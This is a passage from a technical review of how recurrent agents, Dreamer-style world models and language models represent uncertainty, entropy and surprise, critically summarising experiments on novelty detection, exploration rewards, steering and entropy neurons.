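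After a change point, the learner has only one bag from the new position, so its uncertainty nearly triples. After an oddball, its uncertainty rises slightly because the helicopter has drifted for another trial and the bag gave no useful evidence of its position. A signal that tracks surprise should respond equally to the two distant bags, while one that tracks the change in belief should respond mainly to the change point. A signal that tracks remaining uncertainty should stay high after the change point until more bags have landed.

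The best agents that Kumar and colleagues trained behaved roughly as the ideal learner would. Their learning rate increased with the size of the error in the change-point condition and decreased with it in the oddball condition, so a recurrent agent can learn to respond differently to errors of the same size. Agents that placed less weight on future rewards moved the bucket too little after change points and too far after oddballs. The researchers compared these mistakes with the behaviour of people with schizophrenia.

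This doesn't answer the question about state updates, because Kumar and colleagues measured how the bucket moved and did not compare the size of the state update with the remaining uncertainty. Their agents also received an input that identified the condition, so they didn't have to infer whether a distant bag was a change point or an oddball. Another input was the previous prediction error, which would make the hidden state respond to errors even if those errors didn't affect how the agent moved the bucket.

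The researchers instead analysed the hidden states' fixed points, which are states that would stay the same if the input did. A fixed point is unstable if a small disturbance pushes the state away from it. The more an agent's behaviour differed between the two conditions, the more its number of unstable fixed points tended to differ too. The researchers suggest that unstable points may help the network amplify important inputs. But the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.2, so they account for at most 4% of the variance.

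Foucault and Meyniel's networks provide better evidence about lasting uncertainty, although their task had no oddballs. Their learning rate rose after a change point and fell as new symbols arrived, almost exactly as the ideal learner's did. The networks' record of precision controlled this learning rate, and the researchers read that record from the state itself. The state after an update is a better place to look for the network's remaining uncertainty than the size of the update, though the size might indicate that something has happened.

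### A separate place for uncertainty

A designer can reserve part of the state for uncertainty instead of searching for it in a trained state. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* does this with a design based on RWKV, a recurrent architecture that can train on a whole sequence in parallel, as transformers do. The agent keeps running totals of its inputs, uses them to calculate an estimate $\mu_t$ and an uncertainty $\Sigma_t$, and chooses its actions based on both.

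The paper tests a small version of the design on the game described earlier, in which an agent collects noisy readings of a hidden label, −1 or +1, and decides when to stop and guess. A correct guess adds 1 point, a wrong guess subtracts 1, and each extra reading subtracts 0.05. The table compares the design's average score with the scores of an agent without memory and an agent with an ordinary recurrent summary. Each design had three training runs, and the ranges are the spread the paper reports.

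| Agent | All noise levels seen in training | Noisiest episodes seen in training | Noisier than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.909 ± 0.006 | 0.809 ± 0.018 | 0.630 ± 0.008 |
| Recurrent summary | 0.924 ± 0.008 | 0.820 ± 0.021 | 0.643 ± 0.011 |
| Separate estimate and uncertainty | 0.919 ± 0.013 | 0.822 ± 0.030 | 0.650 ± 0.015 |

The paper concludes that explicit uncertainty helps most when the noise is high. The results are in that direction, but the two recurrent designs differ by less than the reported spread, so three runs are not enough to establish whether the advantage is real.

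Storing the variance separately should also give little advantage in this game, because it adds no information. The label is either −1 or +1, so the variance of a belief about it is always one minus the square of the mean. For example, if the agent gives +1 a probability of 0.9, its belief has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. One variant of the design trained $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ to match the mean and variance of the ideal belief about the label. It scored 0.634 when the noise was higher than in training, the lowest of the recurrent designs.

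The agent benefits from knowing the noise level, which determines how informative each reading is. The number of readings, their sum and the sum of their squares contain all the information the readings provide about the label and the noise. An ordinary recurrent network can learn to keep equivalent totals in its hidden state.

Calling part of the state "uncertainty" also leaves open which kind it is. If $\Sigma_t$ measures the scatter of the readings, it estimates the noise, which is aleatoric. It won't shrink as the agent collects evidence, whereas the agent's ignorance about the label will.

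## What do signals inside a learned world model track?

A world model is a network that predicts what an agent will observe and how much reward it will receive if it takes a given action. Dreamer agents use a recurrent state-space model, which produces one probability distribution before each observation and another after it. Researchers can calculate several candidate measures of uncertainty from these distributions without training a probe.

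### A forecast before the image and an estimate after it

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the version in DreamerV3. The model has a deterministic state $h_t$, which carries the history, and a latent $z_t$, which is a random encoding of the current observation $x_t$. With $a_{t-1}$ as the last action,

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \underbrace{p(z_t \mid h_t)}_{\text{prior}}, \qquad \underbrace{q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)}_{\text{posterior}}.$$

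The prior predicts the latent from the history, and the posterior estimates it again after the image arrives. Other networks use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. Earlier versions had Gaussian latents, but *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) replaced them with categorical variables, typically 32 with 32 classes each.

The model generates an imagined rollout by sampling each latent from the prior and feeding it back in with an action, which requires no images. Dreamer learns its policy entirely from such rollouts.

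Suppose a single latent variable records what lies around a corner in a maze, and the prior gives a corridor probability $\tfrac12$, a door $\tfrac14$, a key $\tfrac18$ and lava $\tfrac18$. The entropy of the prior is $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times 2 + \tfrac18 \times 3 + \tfrac18 \times 3 = 1.75$ bits. This is predictive uncertainty about the latent, and the model can compute it before the image arrives. Afterwards, it can also compute the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ of the posterior from the prior:

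| What the image shows | Posterior | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly a corridor | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Clearly lava | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| A blur that makes all four equally likely | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | 0.25 |
| Nothing, because it is dark | Same as the prior | 0 |

In the dark, the divergence is zero, although the agent is as uncertain as before. When the image reveals the class, the divergence equals that class's surprise, $-\log_2 p$. Its average over clear images is 1.75 bits, the entropy of the prior.

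Researchers usually call this divergence Bayesian surprise, which is accurate if the belief is about the latent. But Achiam and Sastry use the same term for a change of belief about the environment's dynamics, which can differ greatly from a change of belief about the latent. Suppose agent A, which knows its coin is fair, has a latent that records which side came up. Every toss moves the latent's distribution from even odds to certainty, a divergence of 1 bit, but the agent's belief that the coin is fair doesn't change. The divergence in a recurrent state-space model therefore behaves much like ordinary surprise.

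In *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks*, Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2023) provide some evidence for this. They trained recurrent state-space models on simulated videos and tested them on pairs of videos, one physically possible and one not, such as a block that stays up with too little support. They counted how often the impossible video was more surprising, measuring surprise first as the negative log-likelihood of the images and then as the divergence. The results differed only slightly between the two measures.

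*Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) encourages exploration by rewarding agents for a divergence of this type. If the latent records each random picture on a noisy television, the reward will not fade, however well the agent has learned to model the television.

Training details also affect both numbers. DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the prior and the posterior. With 32 classes, each variable then has at least 0.127 bits of entropy, so 32 variables have about 4 bits in total even when the network is as certain as it can be. Training ignores the divergence while it is below 1.44 bits, so small values mean little. One loss term also pulls the posterior towards the prior to make latents more predictable. If this leads the encoder to discard an unpredictable detail, that detail won't contribute to the divergence.

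### What disagreement adds

To measure epistemic uncertainty, researchers train several extra predictors alongside the world model. Each predicts the next latent or the next image's encoding from the current state and an action. Like the entropy of the prior, their disagreement can be computed before the observation, but it should be low wherever the predictors have had enough training to learn what to predict.

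The coins show how the three signals differ. The table assumes that the latent records the outcome of the toss and ignores the 1% mixture.

| Coin | Entropy of the prior (bits) | Divergence after the toss (bits) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, and common in training | 1 | 1 | Near 0 |
| Unknown bias, first toss; such coins common in training | 1 | 1 | Near 0 |
| Lands heads 99% of the time, but shows tails; common in training | 0.081 | 6.64 | Near 0 |
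| Of a type rare in training | Unreliable | Unreliable | Probably high |

None of the signals separates the fair coin from the coin of unknown bias. The extra predictors all receive the same $h_t$ and have learned to forecast one half for both coins, so their forecasts match. Disagreement between predictors is a proxy for the ignorance that remains after training. The agent's ignorance about the situation should be in $h_t$, but a researcher would need a probe to recover it, as Foucault and Meyniel did.

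### Detecting a changed world

The divergence is high when forecasts fail, so it might indicate that the environment has changed since training. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) tested this with DreamerV2 in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*. They define a novelty as a sudden, permanent change in how the world looks or works that the agent could not have anticipated.

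A detector needs a threshold, and choosing one by hand requires some idea of what changes to expect. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead calculate a threshold from the model at every step. They compare the full posterior with the model's estimates when it lacks the image, the history or both. If $h_0$ is an empty history, they expect that in a familiar world

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_0)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, q(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)\big).$$

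The left side measures how much further the model is from the full posterior when the image is dropped. The right side measures how much closer the model is to the full posterior with the image alone than with neither image nor history. A step that violates the inequality counts as a novelty.

The bound is easier to understand when the full posterior is certain of one class, $k$. It then reduces to

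$$p(k \mid h_t) \times q(k \mid h_0, x_t) \ge p(k \mid h_0).$$

Suppose the model would give class $k$ a probability of $\tfrac{1}{32}$, or 0.031, with no information. If the history gives it $\tfrac12$ and the image alone gives it 0.8, the product is 0.4 and the detector raises no alarm. If the history gives it 0.01 and the image still gives it 0.8, the product is 0.008 and the detector raises an alarm. So when the image is clear, the detector flags outcomes that the history made less likely than they would be with no history.

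This rule should tolerate randomness that the model knows about. If a familiar television shows one of 1,024 equally likely pictures, the model gives each a probability of 1/1024. Without its history, the model should give the picture shown no more than that, so the bound should hold. An unlucky outcome can still cause a false alarm. If the model knows that a coin lands heads 99% of the time, and would give even odds without its history, a tail violates the bound because 0.01 is less than 0.5, even though the coin may not have changed. Zollicoffer and colleagues distinguish permanent changes from one-off errors in their definition, but the bound cannot make that distinction because it applies to one step at a time. They also acknowledge that the bound is an approximation and can fail without any novelty.

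The bound's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment the researchers tested. An earlier ensemble-based method, RIQN, had false-alarm rates between 17% and 43% on four Atari games. The bound detected invisible cars in *Freeway* almost immediately, but took 53 steps on average to detect that one of the agent's arms had been disabled in *Boxing*.

The altered environments for four simulated robots included Gaussian noise in the images and changes to the robot's body or to its friction and damping. The table gives AUROC scores for the divergence without the bound, where 0.5 is chance. When two scores are given, the first is for a smaller change and the second for a larger one.

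| Change | Cartpole | Quadruped | Humanoid | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light image noise | 0.853 | 0.839 | 0.755 | 0.573 |
| Heavy image noise | ≥ 0.99 | ≥ 0.99 | ≥ 0.99 | 0.911 |
| Different body | 0.799, 0.774 | 0.908, 0.901 | 0.925, ≥ 0.99 | ≥ 0.99, ≥ 0.99 |
| Different friction or damping | 0.784, 0.770 | 0.512, 0.507 | 0.748, 0.845 | 0.961, ≥ 0.99 |

Heavy noise raised the divergence very reliably, while extra damping in the quadruped's joints went almost undetected. Zollicoffer and colleagues count noise as a novelty, so they did not try to separate it from a change in how the world works. These results suggest that the size of the divergence would not distinguish the two.

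The divergence also responds to gaps in training. In one maze, the agent had always walked from left to right and had never needed to look at the back of a door. When it later saw the back of the door, the detector flagged a novelty, although the door had always been there. The detector's accuracy at identifying the intended novelty, a goal that no longer worked, was 0.49, and it rose to 0.91 when the researchers trained the agent from both sides of the maze. The divergence can therefore reflect ignorance left by training, but only after that ignorance has caused a bad forecast.

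A high divergence also had little effect on the agent's behaviour, because the policy receives $h_t$ and $z_t$ as inputs but not the divergence between the two distributions. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared the divergence with the entropy of the agent's choice of action, which measures how undecided the agent was, and found only a weak relationship, whether or not the detector had flagged a novelty.

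### The same signal as a sign of noise

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, which shares several authors with the earlier novelty-detection study, uses a high value of the same divergence as a sign that a sensor has probably failed and that the agent should ignore that sensor, whereas the earlier study uses it as a sign that the world may have changed and that the agent should perhaps stop.

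The researchers trained DreamerV3 agents in CARLA, a driving simulator, and in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks. The divergence rose with the intensity of the noise they added to the sensors. Their method computes the divergence for each sensor, then masks the sensors one at a time, starting with the most surprising, and keeps the combination with the lowest divergence. The researchers also masked random sensors during training to prepare the model for missing inputs.

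As more sensors failed in CARLA, agents that used the method generally kept higher scores than ordinary agents or agents trained with random masking alone. Under Gaussian noise, they did about as well as agents trained on such noise. At least one sensor always remained intact, so the agents always had some reliable input.

But choosing the least surprising sensors has two risks. If only one camera shows a child running into the road, that camera may be the most surprising, and the method could mask it. The rule may also favour sensors that provide little information. In the maze example, a dark image had a divergence of zero, while a clear image of lava had 3 bits. The paper allows designers to specify sensors that the agent must keep.

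A short appendix to the paper tests changes that carry meaning in Crafter, a survival game. In one version, certain cows attack like zombies, and in another, all the grass turns yellow. The agent can safely ignore the colour of the grass, but not the behaviour of the cows. The paper reports "some potential" for improved stability, but it treats both changes as semantic noise, so it does not test whether the divergence can distinguish a distraction from a change the agent needs to respond to.

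For agents with a single sensor, the main method uses a different signal, which is the model's error in reconstructing the current image without any history. If this error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, the agent ignores the image and relies on its own predictions. The error measures how unfamiliar the image is, not how unexpected it is. If the model predicted a corridor but the image clearly shows lava, the divergence should be high and the reconstruction error low. Using both signals could therefore help distinguish an unexpected event from a corrupted image, though an unfamiliar object might still look like corruption.

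The paper also tested the divergence in this role, in a driving task with 75% of the images corrupted. With the divergence, average scores ranged from 72 for jitter to 276 for occlusion, with standard deviations of 130 to 333. A classifier trained to recognise Gaussian noise scored 572 on that noise but −578 on glare. The divergence therefore generalised better across types of corruption than the classifier did, but it was not dependable.

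Comparing observations over time could help separate noise from change, as in Piray and Daw's model, which uses the correlation between consecutive rewards. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* similarly associates noise with persistently high surprise that has no corresponding structure in the environment, but its algorithms do not check for such structure.

### Disagreement as a reward for exploration

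An agent cannot compute the divergence in an imagined rollout, because there is no new image, but it can still compute disagreement and use it to plan visits to places that it expects to learn from. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced an agent called Plan2Explore that does this.

Plan2Explore trains five small networks to predict the encoding of the next image. If network $k$ predicts $\mu_k$ and the average prediction is $\bar\mu$, the reward for exploration is the variance

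$$D = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2, \qquad K = 5.$$

Sekar and colleagues derive this from the entropy decomposition. They treat the five networks as candidate models that each predict a Gaussian with the same fixed variance. The aleatoric term is then constant, so maximising the total entropy also maximises the epistemic term. The total entropy has no convenient formula, but it grows as the five predictions move apart, so they use the variance of the predictions instead.

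Unlike prediction error, this reward should fade even when outcomes are random. Suppose the next encoding is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Predicting 0 gives the lowest average squared error, so with enough data all five networks converge to 0. Their disagreement then vanishes, although the squared error stays at 1. But because the networks predict only an average, their disagreement can't reflect different estimates of the amount of noise. A network trained on outcomes that were always 0 would also predict 0.

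Sekar and colleagues let the agent explore 20 simulated control tasks without any rewards. They then gave it a reward function and trained a policy inside the world model it had learned. The agent outperformed earlier unsupervised exploration methods and performed nearly as well as Dreamer agents that had received rewards throughout. This is good evidence that disagreement is useful for collecting data, but weaker evidence that disagreement is unaffected by noise, since the simulated physics in these tasks is deterministic.

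### Imagined rollouts that return to the familiar

Other agents treat disagreement among an ensemble's models as a warning. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), MBPO uses an ensemble to decide how far to trust imagined rollouts, and MOPO subtracts a penalty from imagined rewards where the ensemble is uncertain. Both methods rely on disagreement being high where imagined experience is wrong.

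That assumption has the most support for models that predict the environment's own variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, generates imagined rollouts in such variables and proves that, under certain conditions, disagreement stays above zero outside the training data. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) asked whether disagreement is equally informative for rollouts in a learned latent space.

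The researchers trained recurrent state-space models on four simulated control tasks (Cartpole Swingup, Cheetah Run, Hopper Hop and Walker Run), with five random seeds for each. They tested both Gaussian and categorical latents. They also measured how much an ensemble of five extra predictors disagreed about the next state. To compare imagined trajectories with real ones, they added a decoder that estimated the robot's body position from the latent. Adding the decoder had a negligible effect on the agents' performance.

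Berger and colleagues chose starting points from the states that the agents visited or imagined, using those with the lowest disagreement as familiar points and those with the highest as unfamiliar ones. They generated 50 imagined steps from each, then ran the same actions in the real simulator. The position error was the average distance between the imagined and simulated positions.

In rollouts from familiar starting points, the position error grew while disagreement stayed low and stable. In rollouts from unfamiliar ones, disagreement started high but quickly fell to the same level, even though the position error kept growing. Results were similar for Gaussian and categorical latents. Berger and colleagues show these relationships as average curves over the 50 steps and do not give correlation coefficients.

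Disagreement may have fallen partly because the starting points were selected for extremely high disagreement. Such states tend to have less of it a few steps later, regardless of the model. But the same effect should have made disagreement rise from the familiar starting points, and it did not. Some of the position error may also come from the random sampling of latents, which disagreement isn't meant to measure.

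Berger and colleagues' explanation is that the model draws imagined rollouts towards parts of the latent space that were well covered in training. To illustrate this, they projected the latent states onto two dimensions and plotted the typical direction of movement at each point. A rollout from an unfamiliar state joined the main flow of familiar states. By contrast, a model that predicts a similar robot's own variables became unstable, with high disagreement. They caution that the plots are qualitative and that readers should treat them as observations, not definitive findings.

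An invented example shows how such an attraction would hide an error. Suppose a robot stays 8 units from the nearest posture it met in training, but its model halves the imagined distance at every step. Disagreement is proportional to the imagined distance, so it halves too.

| Imagined step | Imagined distance from familiar postures | Disagreement (arbitrary units) | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
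| 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

Disagreement falls and position error rises because the imagined robot is recovering. Disagreement is still a reasonable local measure, because it estimates how well training has constrained the model's prediction of the next step from the current latent. Here the latent is familiar, so that prediction is well constrained, even though the rollout made a mistake in reaching it.

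These errors also affected predicted rewards. Berger and colleagues compared the rewards the model predicted with those the simulator gave for the same actions. The predictions were accurate when the model received images, but systematically too high in imagined rollouts. A trained agent often does well, so the familiar parts of the latent space may also be the ones with high rewards. The policy could then learn from successes that would not happen in the real environment. But Dreamer usually trains on imagined rollouts of about 15 steps, so the harm may be smaller than these 50-step tests suggest.

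The results show a limit on any measure of ignorance computed from a latent state. If an imagined rollout that has gone wrong and one that has not reach the same latent state, any function of that state has the same value for both, so a larger ensemble or a better probe would not distinguish them. Berger and colleagues likewise suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone can't solve the problem, and that the latent dynamics may have to change.

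A measure that kept a record of earlier steps could do somewhat better. In the invented example, a running total of disagreement would include the 8 units from the start of the rollout, but it would still miss any errors on which all the predictors agreed. A real image could also expose the error, because the posterior would move away from the prior. In Berger and colleagues' tests, the position error from unfamiliar starting points did fall when the model received images, but an agent learning from an imagined rollout receives none.

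## Do language models represent entropy and surprise?

In a recurrent state-space model, researchers can calculate entropy and surprise from distributions in the model's state. A language model's only explicit forecast is its output, a probability for each possible next token. Researchers have to examine its hidden states to find out whether it also represents entropy or surprise internally, though some of these quantities are certain to be there.

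### What the last state must contain

A transformer computes its forecast from $h_t$, the residual stream after the last layer at position $t$, using the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and the softmax. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, describe a step that comes first, layer normalisation (LN), which subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

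$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(h_t)\big).$$

Anyone with $h_t$ and the weights can therefore calculate the next-token entropy $H_t$ exactly, so finding it in the last hidden state is expected. A linear probe might still miss it. If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by $d$, entropy is highest at $d = 0$ and falls as $d$ moves away from 0 in either direction, so no weighted sum of the scores can reproduce it.

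The guarantee is weaker in earlier layers, because later layers add information from other positions. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding to an earlier layer anyway. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) describes this method and a variant, the tuned lens, which first corrects the state with a learned linear map. Using the logit lens, *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) found that the probabilities of known next words changed sharply between the second-to-last layer and the last in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. So a forecast read from a middle layer can differ a lot from the model's actual forecast.

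Entropy one step further ahead, $H_{t+1}$, also depends on a token that hasn't arrived. Suppose the next token is equally likely to be "Los" or "New". "Los" is always followed by "Angeles", and "New" is equally likely to be followed by "York" or "Jersey". $H_{t+1}$ will then be 0 or 1 bit, and the state at $t$ can at most provide a forecast of it, which averages half a bit. The next-token distribution doesn't determine even this average, because if "New" were always followed by "York", the average would be zero but the next-token distribution would be the same.

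The model is not guaranteed to represent the surprise of the latest token, $s_t$, either. Surprise depends on the forecast that the model finished computing in the last layer at position $t-1$. But attention in any layer reads only that layer's inputs at earlier positions, so no layer at position $t$ can read the finished forecast. The token's input vector doesn't record its probability either. To represent surprise in a middle layer, the model has to estimate it from unfinished forecasts or recompute it from the text.

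### Curves in layer 21

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for entropy and surprise in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. They compared the base model, trained only to predict text, with the instruct model, trained further to reply as an assistant. Both models read the same web text, and the instruct model separately read replies it had generated itself.

| Quantity at position $t$ | Symbol | What determines it |
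|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the forecast for the next token | $H_t$ | The last hidden state at $t$ |
| Entropy one step further ahead | $H_{t+1}$ | The text so far and the next token |
| Entropy of the forecast for the latest token | $H_{t-1}$ | The last hidden state at $t-1$ |
| Surprise of the latest token | $s_t$ | The forecast at $t-1$ and the latest token |
| Surprise of the token before it | $s_{t-1}$ | The forecast at $t-2$ and the token before the latest |
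| Excess surprise of the latest token | $s_t - H_{t-1}$ | The forecast at $t-1$ and the latest token |
| Backward running averages of entropy and surprise | | Recent positions |
| Forward running averages of entropy and surprise | | Positions still to come |

For each quantity, they sorted hidden states by its value, divided them into bins, and averaged the states in each bin to get a centroid. At layer 21, each quantity's centroids traced a one-dimensional curve ordered from low values to high.

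An ordered curve of averages doesn't show that the quantity can be recovered from a single state. Suppose the averages of the lowest and highest bins differ by a tenth of the standard deviation within each bin. With 10,000 states per bin, the two averages would be clearly distinct, but a probe classifying single states into those two bins would have an AUROC of only 0.53, barely above chance. G. and Lindsey describe the representations as easily decoded but don't report how accurately a value can be recovered from a single state. Surprising tokens also tend to be rare, so the surprise curve may partly reflect token frequency. Comparing the same token in contexts where it was expected and unexpected would help separate the two.

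The curves for the base model on web text and the instruct model on its own replies pointed in different directions. G. and Lindsey compared directions using the cosine of the angle between corresponding centroids, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. When both models read web text, the cosines at layer 21 were between 0.33 and 0.74, except for the entropy of the forecast for the latest token (0.07). When the instruct model read its own replies instead, the cosines were between −0.06 and −0.38. G. and Lindsey call the subspaces nearly orthogonal, though a cosine of −0.38 means an angle of 112 degrees, noticeably more than 90.

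As a control, G. and Lindsey had the same instruct model read conversations in the same format, but in some of them they replaced its replies with those of a small Qwen model. The centroids for the two sets of conversations were still nearly orthogonal, so the difference seems to depend mostly on whose text the model is reading.

It is less clear whether the curves keep their shape. In the paper's appendix, a similarity score that ignores rotation (1 is a perfect match) is at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities compared, but the main text gives scores of 0.2 to 0.5.

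Good results on ordinary text are little assurance that a probe for surprise will work while the model is generating. If the model represented surprise linearly both on web text and in its own replies, with a cosine of −0.2 between the two directions, a probe fitted on web text would give slightly lower readings as surprise rose in the replies.

### How a surprising token changes the next forecast

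The instruct model is much less uncertain when it reads its own replies, with a median entropy of 0.02 nats, compared with 1.74 nats on web text. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Chat replies may simply be more predictable than web pages, so G. and Lindsey had five instruct models read each other's answers to 20 questions. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. In further tests, the effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion.

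A model's own text contains few high-surprise tokens. G. and Lindsey therefore suspected that low surprise leads to low entropy in the forecasts that follow. To test this, they took a fixed context where the model's forecast had entropy $H$, appended one token with surprise $S$, and measured the entropy $H'$ of the next forecast. They repeated this with tokens from 20 ranks of the forecast, starting with the most likely.

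They did this for the instruct model at the end of 20 chat prompts, for the instruct model on 50 passages of web text without chat formatting, and for the base model on web text. In each condition, the relative change in entropy was roughly a linear function of the excess surprise divided by $H$:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\, \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

The sensitivity $a$ was similar in all three conditions. The intercept $\beta$ was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in the chat format.

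Multiplying through by $H$ gives

$$H' \approx (1 + \beta - a)\,H + a\,S.$$

When $\beta = 0$, the new entropy is a weighted average of the old entropy and the latest surprise. So on web text, the model's entropy behaves like a running estimate of how surprising the text has been, with learning rate $a$. This is reasonable behaviour when a document's predictability isn't known in advance.

As an example, suppose the old entropy is 2 nats and $a = 0.2$, with $\beta = 0$ on web text and $\beta = -0.5$ in chat. (These values are made up to show how the equation works and are not the fitted ones.)

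| Surprise of the appended token (nats) | Relative excess surprise | New entropy on web text (nats) | New entropy in chat (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

When a token is exactly as surprising as expected, the entropy stays the same on web text but halves in chat. When a model samples tokens from its own predictions, the average surprise equals the entropy, so $\beta$ is also the average relative change in entropy per sampled token.

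One reason to be careful with this fit is that the chat measurements all come from the end of a prompt, just before the model begins its reply. The first word of a reply may settle a lot about what follows, so some of the drop could come from the position rather than the chat format. Comparing these measurements with later positions in the same replies would help separate the two effects.

Dividing both sides of the equation by $H$ causes another problem. Suppose the appended token has 0.5 nats of surprise and the new entropy is 0.5 nats in every context. Both ratios are −0.5 for a context with $H = 1$, and 4 for one with $H = 0.1$. These two points lie on a line with a slope of 1, although surprise had no effect on the new entropy. Calculating the slope within each context would avoid this because $H$ is fixed there, but G. and Lindsey plot all the contexts in a condition together with a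 single fit.

### Decoding and steering

The regression cannot show whether the model uses its internal representation of surprise. G. and Lindsey tested that by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. If $c_k$ is the centroid for bin $k$ and $\bar{c}$ is the average state, steering with strength $f$ changes a state to

$$h + f\,(c_k - \bar{c}).$$

Steering towards the high-surprise centroids in layers 0 to 39 with $f = 0.5$ raised the entropy of the output, and steering towards the low-surprise centroids lowered it. The change in output entropy was roughly as large as the change in surprise that the centroids represented.

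Steering towards the centroids for next-token entropy barely changed the model's actual next-token entropy. G. and Lindsey used $f = 1.5$ in layers 4 to 20, on eight chat contexts and eight passages of web text. The target entropies ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats, but the actual entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text. The slope of actual against target entropy was 0.011 in chat and 0.035 on web text, whereas it would be close to 1 if the representation controlled entropy.

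So the hidden states contain a representation of entropy, but changing it seems to have little effect on the entropy of the output. This is consistent with the last state fully determining the output. A forecast can be uncertain because many tokens have similar scores, and shifting the middle-layer states along the average direction that accompanies this uncertainty need not change any of those scores.

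However, the surprise experiment kept steering through layers 21 to 39 and the entropy experiment did not, so later layers had more chance to undo the entropy steering. A fairer comparison would use the same layers and steering strength for both, and would include random directions. Still, general damage to the hidden states probably doesn't explain the surprise results, because steering towards low surprise made the forecasts more certain.

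Like surprise, entropy can mark text as the model's own. When G. and Lindsey asked the instruct model to think of a food and explain its interest, it usually settled on the same few foods, while the base model's choices varied much more. When the researchers started the reply with a different topic, the instruct model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the prompt had asked for that topic.

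When asked, the model could also report that someone else had written the start of its reply. G. and Lindsey reversed this answer by swapping the stored activations for the user's prompt with those for a different prompt. When they kept only the part of the resulting change in activations that lay in the subspace of the entropy and surprise centroids, the answer did not change. Keeping only the rest reproduced the whole effect. The model's explicit judgement that a reply is not its own therefore doesn't seem to depend on these representations of surprise.

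G. and Lindsey acknowledge that they ran some of their experiments only on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, that their models are well behind the frontier, and that their prompts are simple. They did not test agents whose own messages alternate with long tool outputs and documents. They also do not know how the representation of surprise changes the output's entropy.

### Neurons that rescale the output

One possible route is a small group of neurons in the last layer. Katz and Belinkov noticed them in 2023, and Gurnee and colleagues named them "entropy neurons" in 2024 because activating them changed the output's entropy more than activating other neurons did. Stolfo and colleagues then worked out how they operate.

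In GPT-2 Small, the hidden state has 768 dimensions, but about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the token scores when the model multiplies the hidden state by $W_U$. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. They still affect the output because making the hidden state larger increases its standard deviation, which layer normalisation divides by.

Suppose the part of the state that affects the token scores has length 10, and entropy neurons add a perpendicular vector of length 17.3 that doesn't affect them. The total length is now $\sqrt{10^2 + 17.3^2} = 20$, so after normalisation the part that affects the scores is half as long as it would have been without the added vector. This halves every score, as a temperature of 2 does, so the entropy rises but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

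To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average value, once with the normalisation free to adjust and once with it held fixed. Holding it fixed did not significantly change the effect on the loss for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it changed the effect substantially for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of it. They found similar neurons in several other model families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

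These neurons raise entropy when the model is continuing a repeated sequence, which limits the loss if the repetition stops. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move the prediction towards or away from overall token frequencies, which are a sensible default when the context gives little guidance. So next-token entropy depends partly on components that are not specific to any token. G. and Lindsey did not test whether their surprise representation acts through either group of neurons.

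Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, followed up the finding about repetition. They gave models a false statement and then repeated its beginning, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could copy "Italy", answer "France" from memory, or say something else. In Phi-1.5, they replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with their averages. Of the answers that were originally neither copied nor remembered, 2.5% switched to copying, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Of the answers from memory, 0.4% switched to copying, compared with 0.2% for the random sets.

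The effect in Phi-1.5 is therefore real but small. It was less distinctive in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, where the entropy neurons changed more answers than 91% and 92.5% of the random sets did, short of the usual 5% significance threshold. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's most likely token. Dividing every score by the same number can't change which is highest, so the changed answers must come from something these neurons do besides uniform rescaling.

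### Uncertainty over a chain of reasoning

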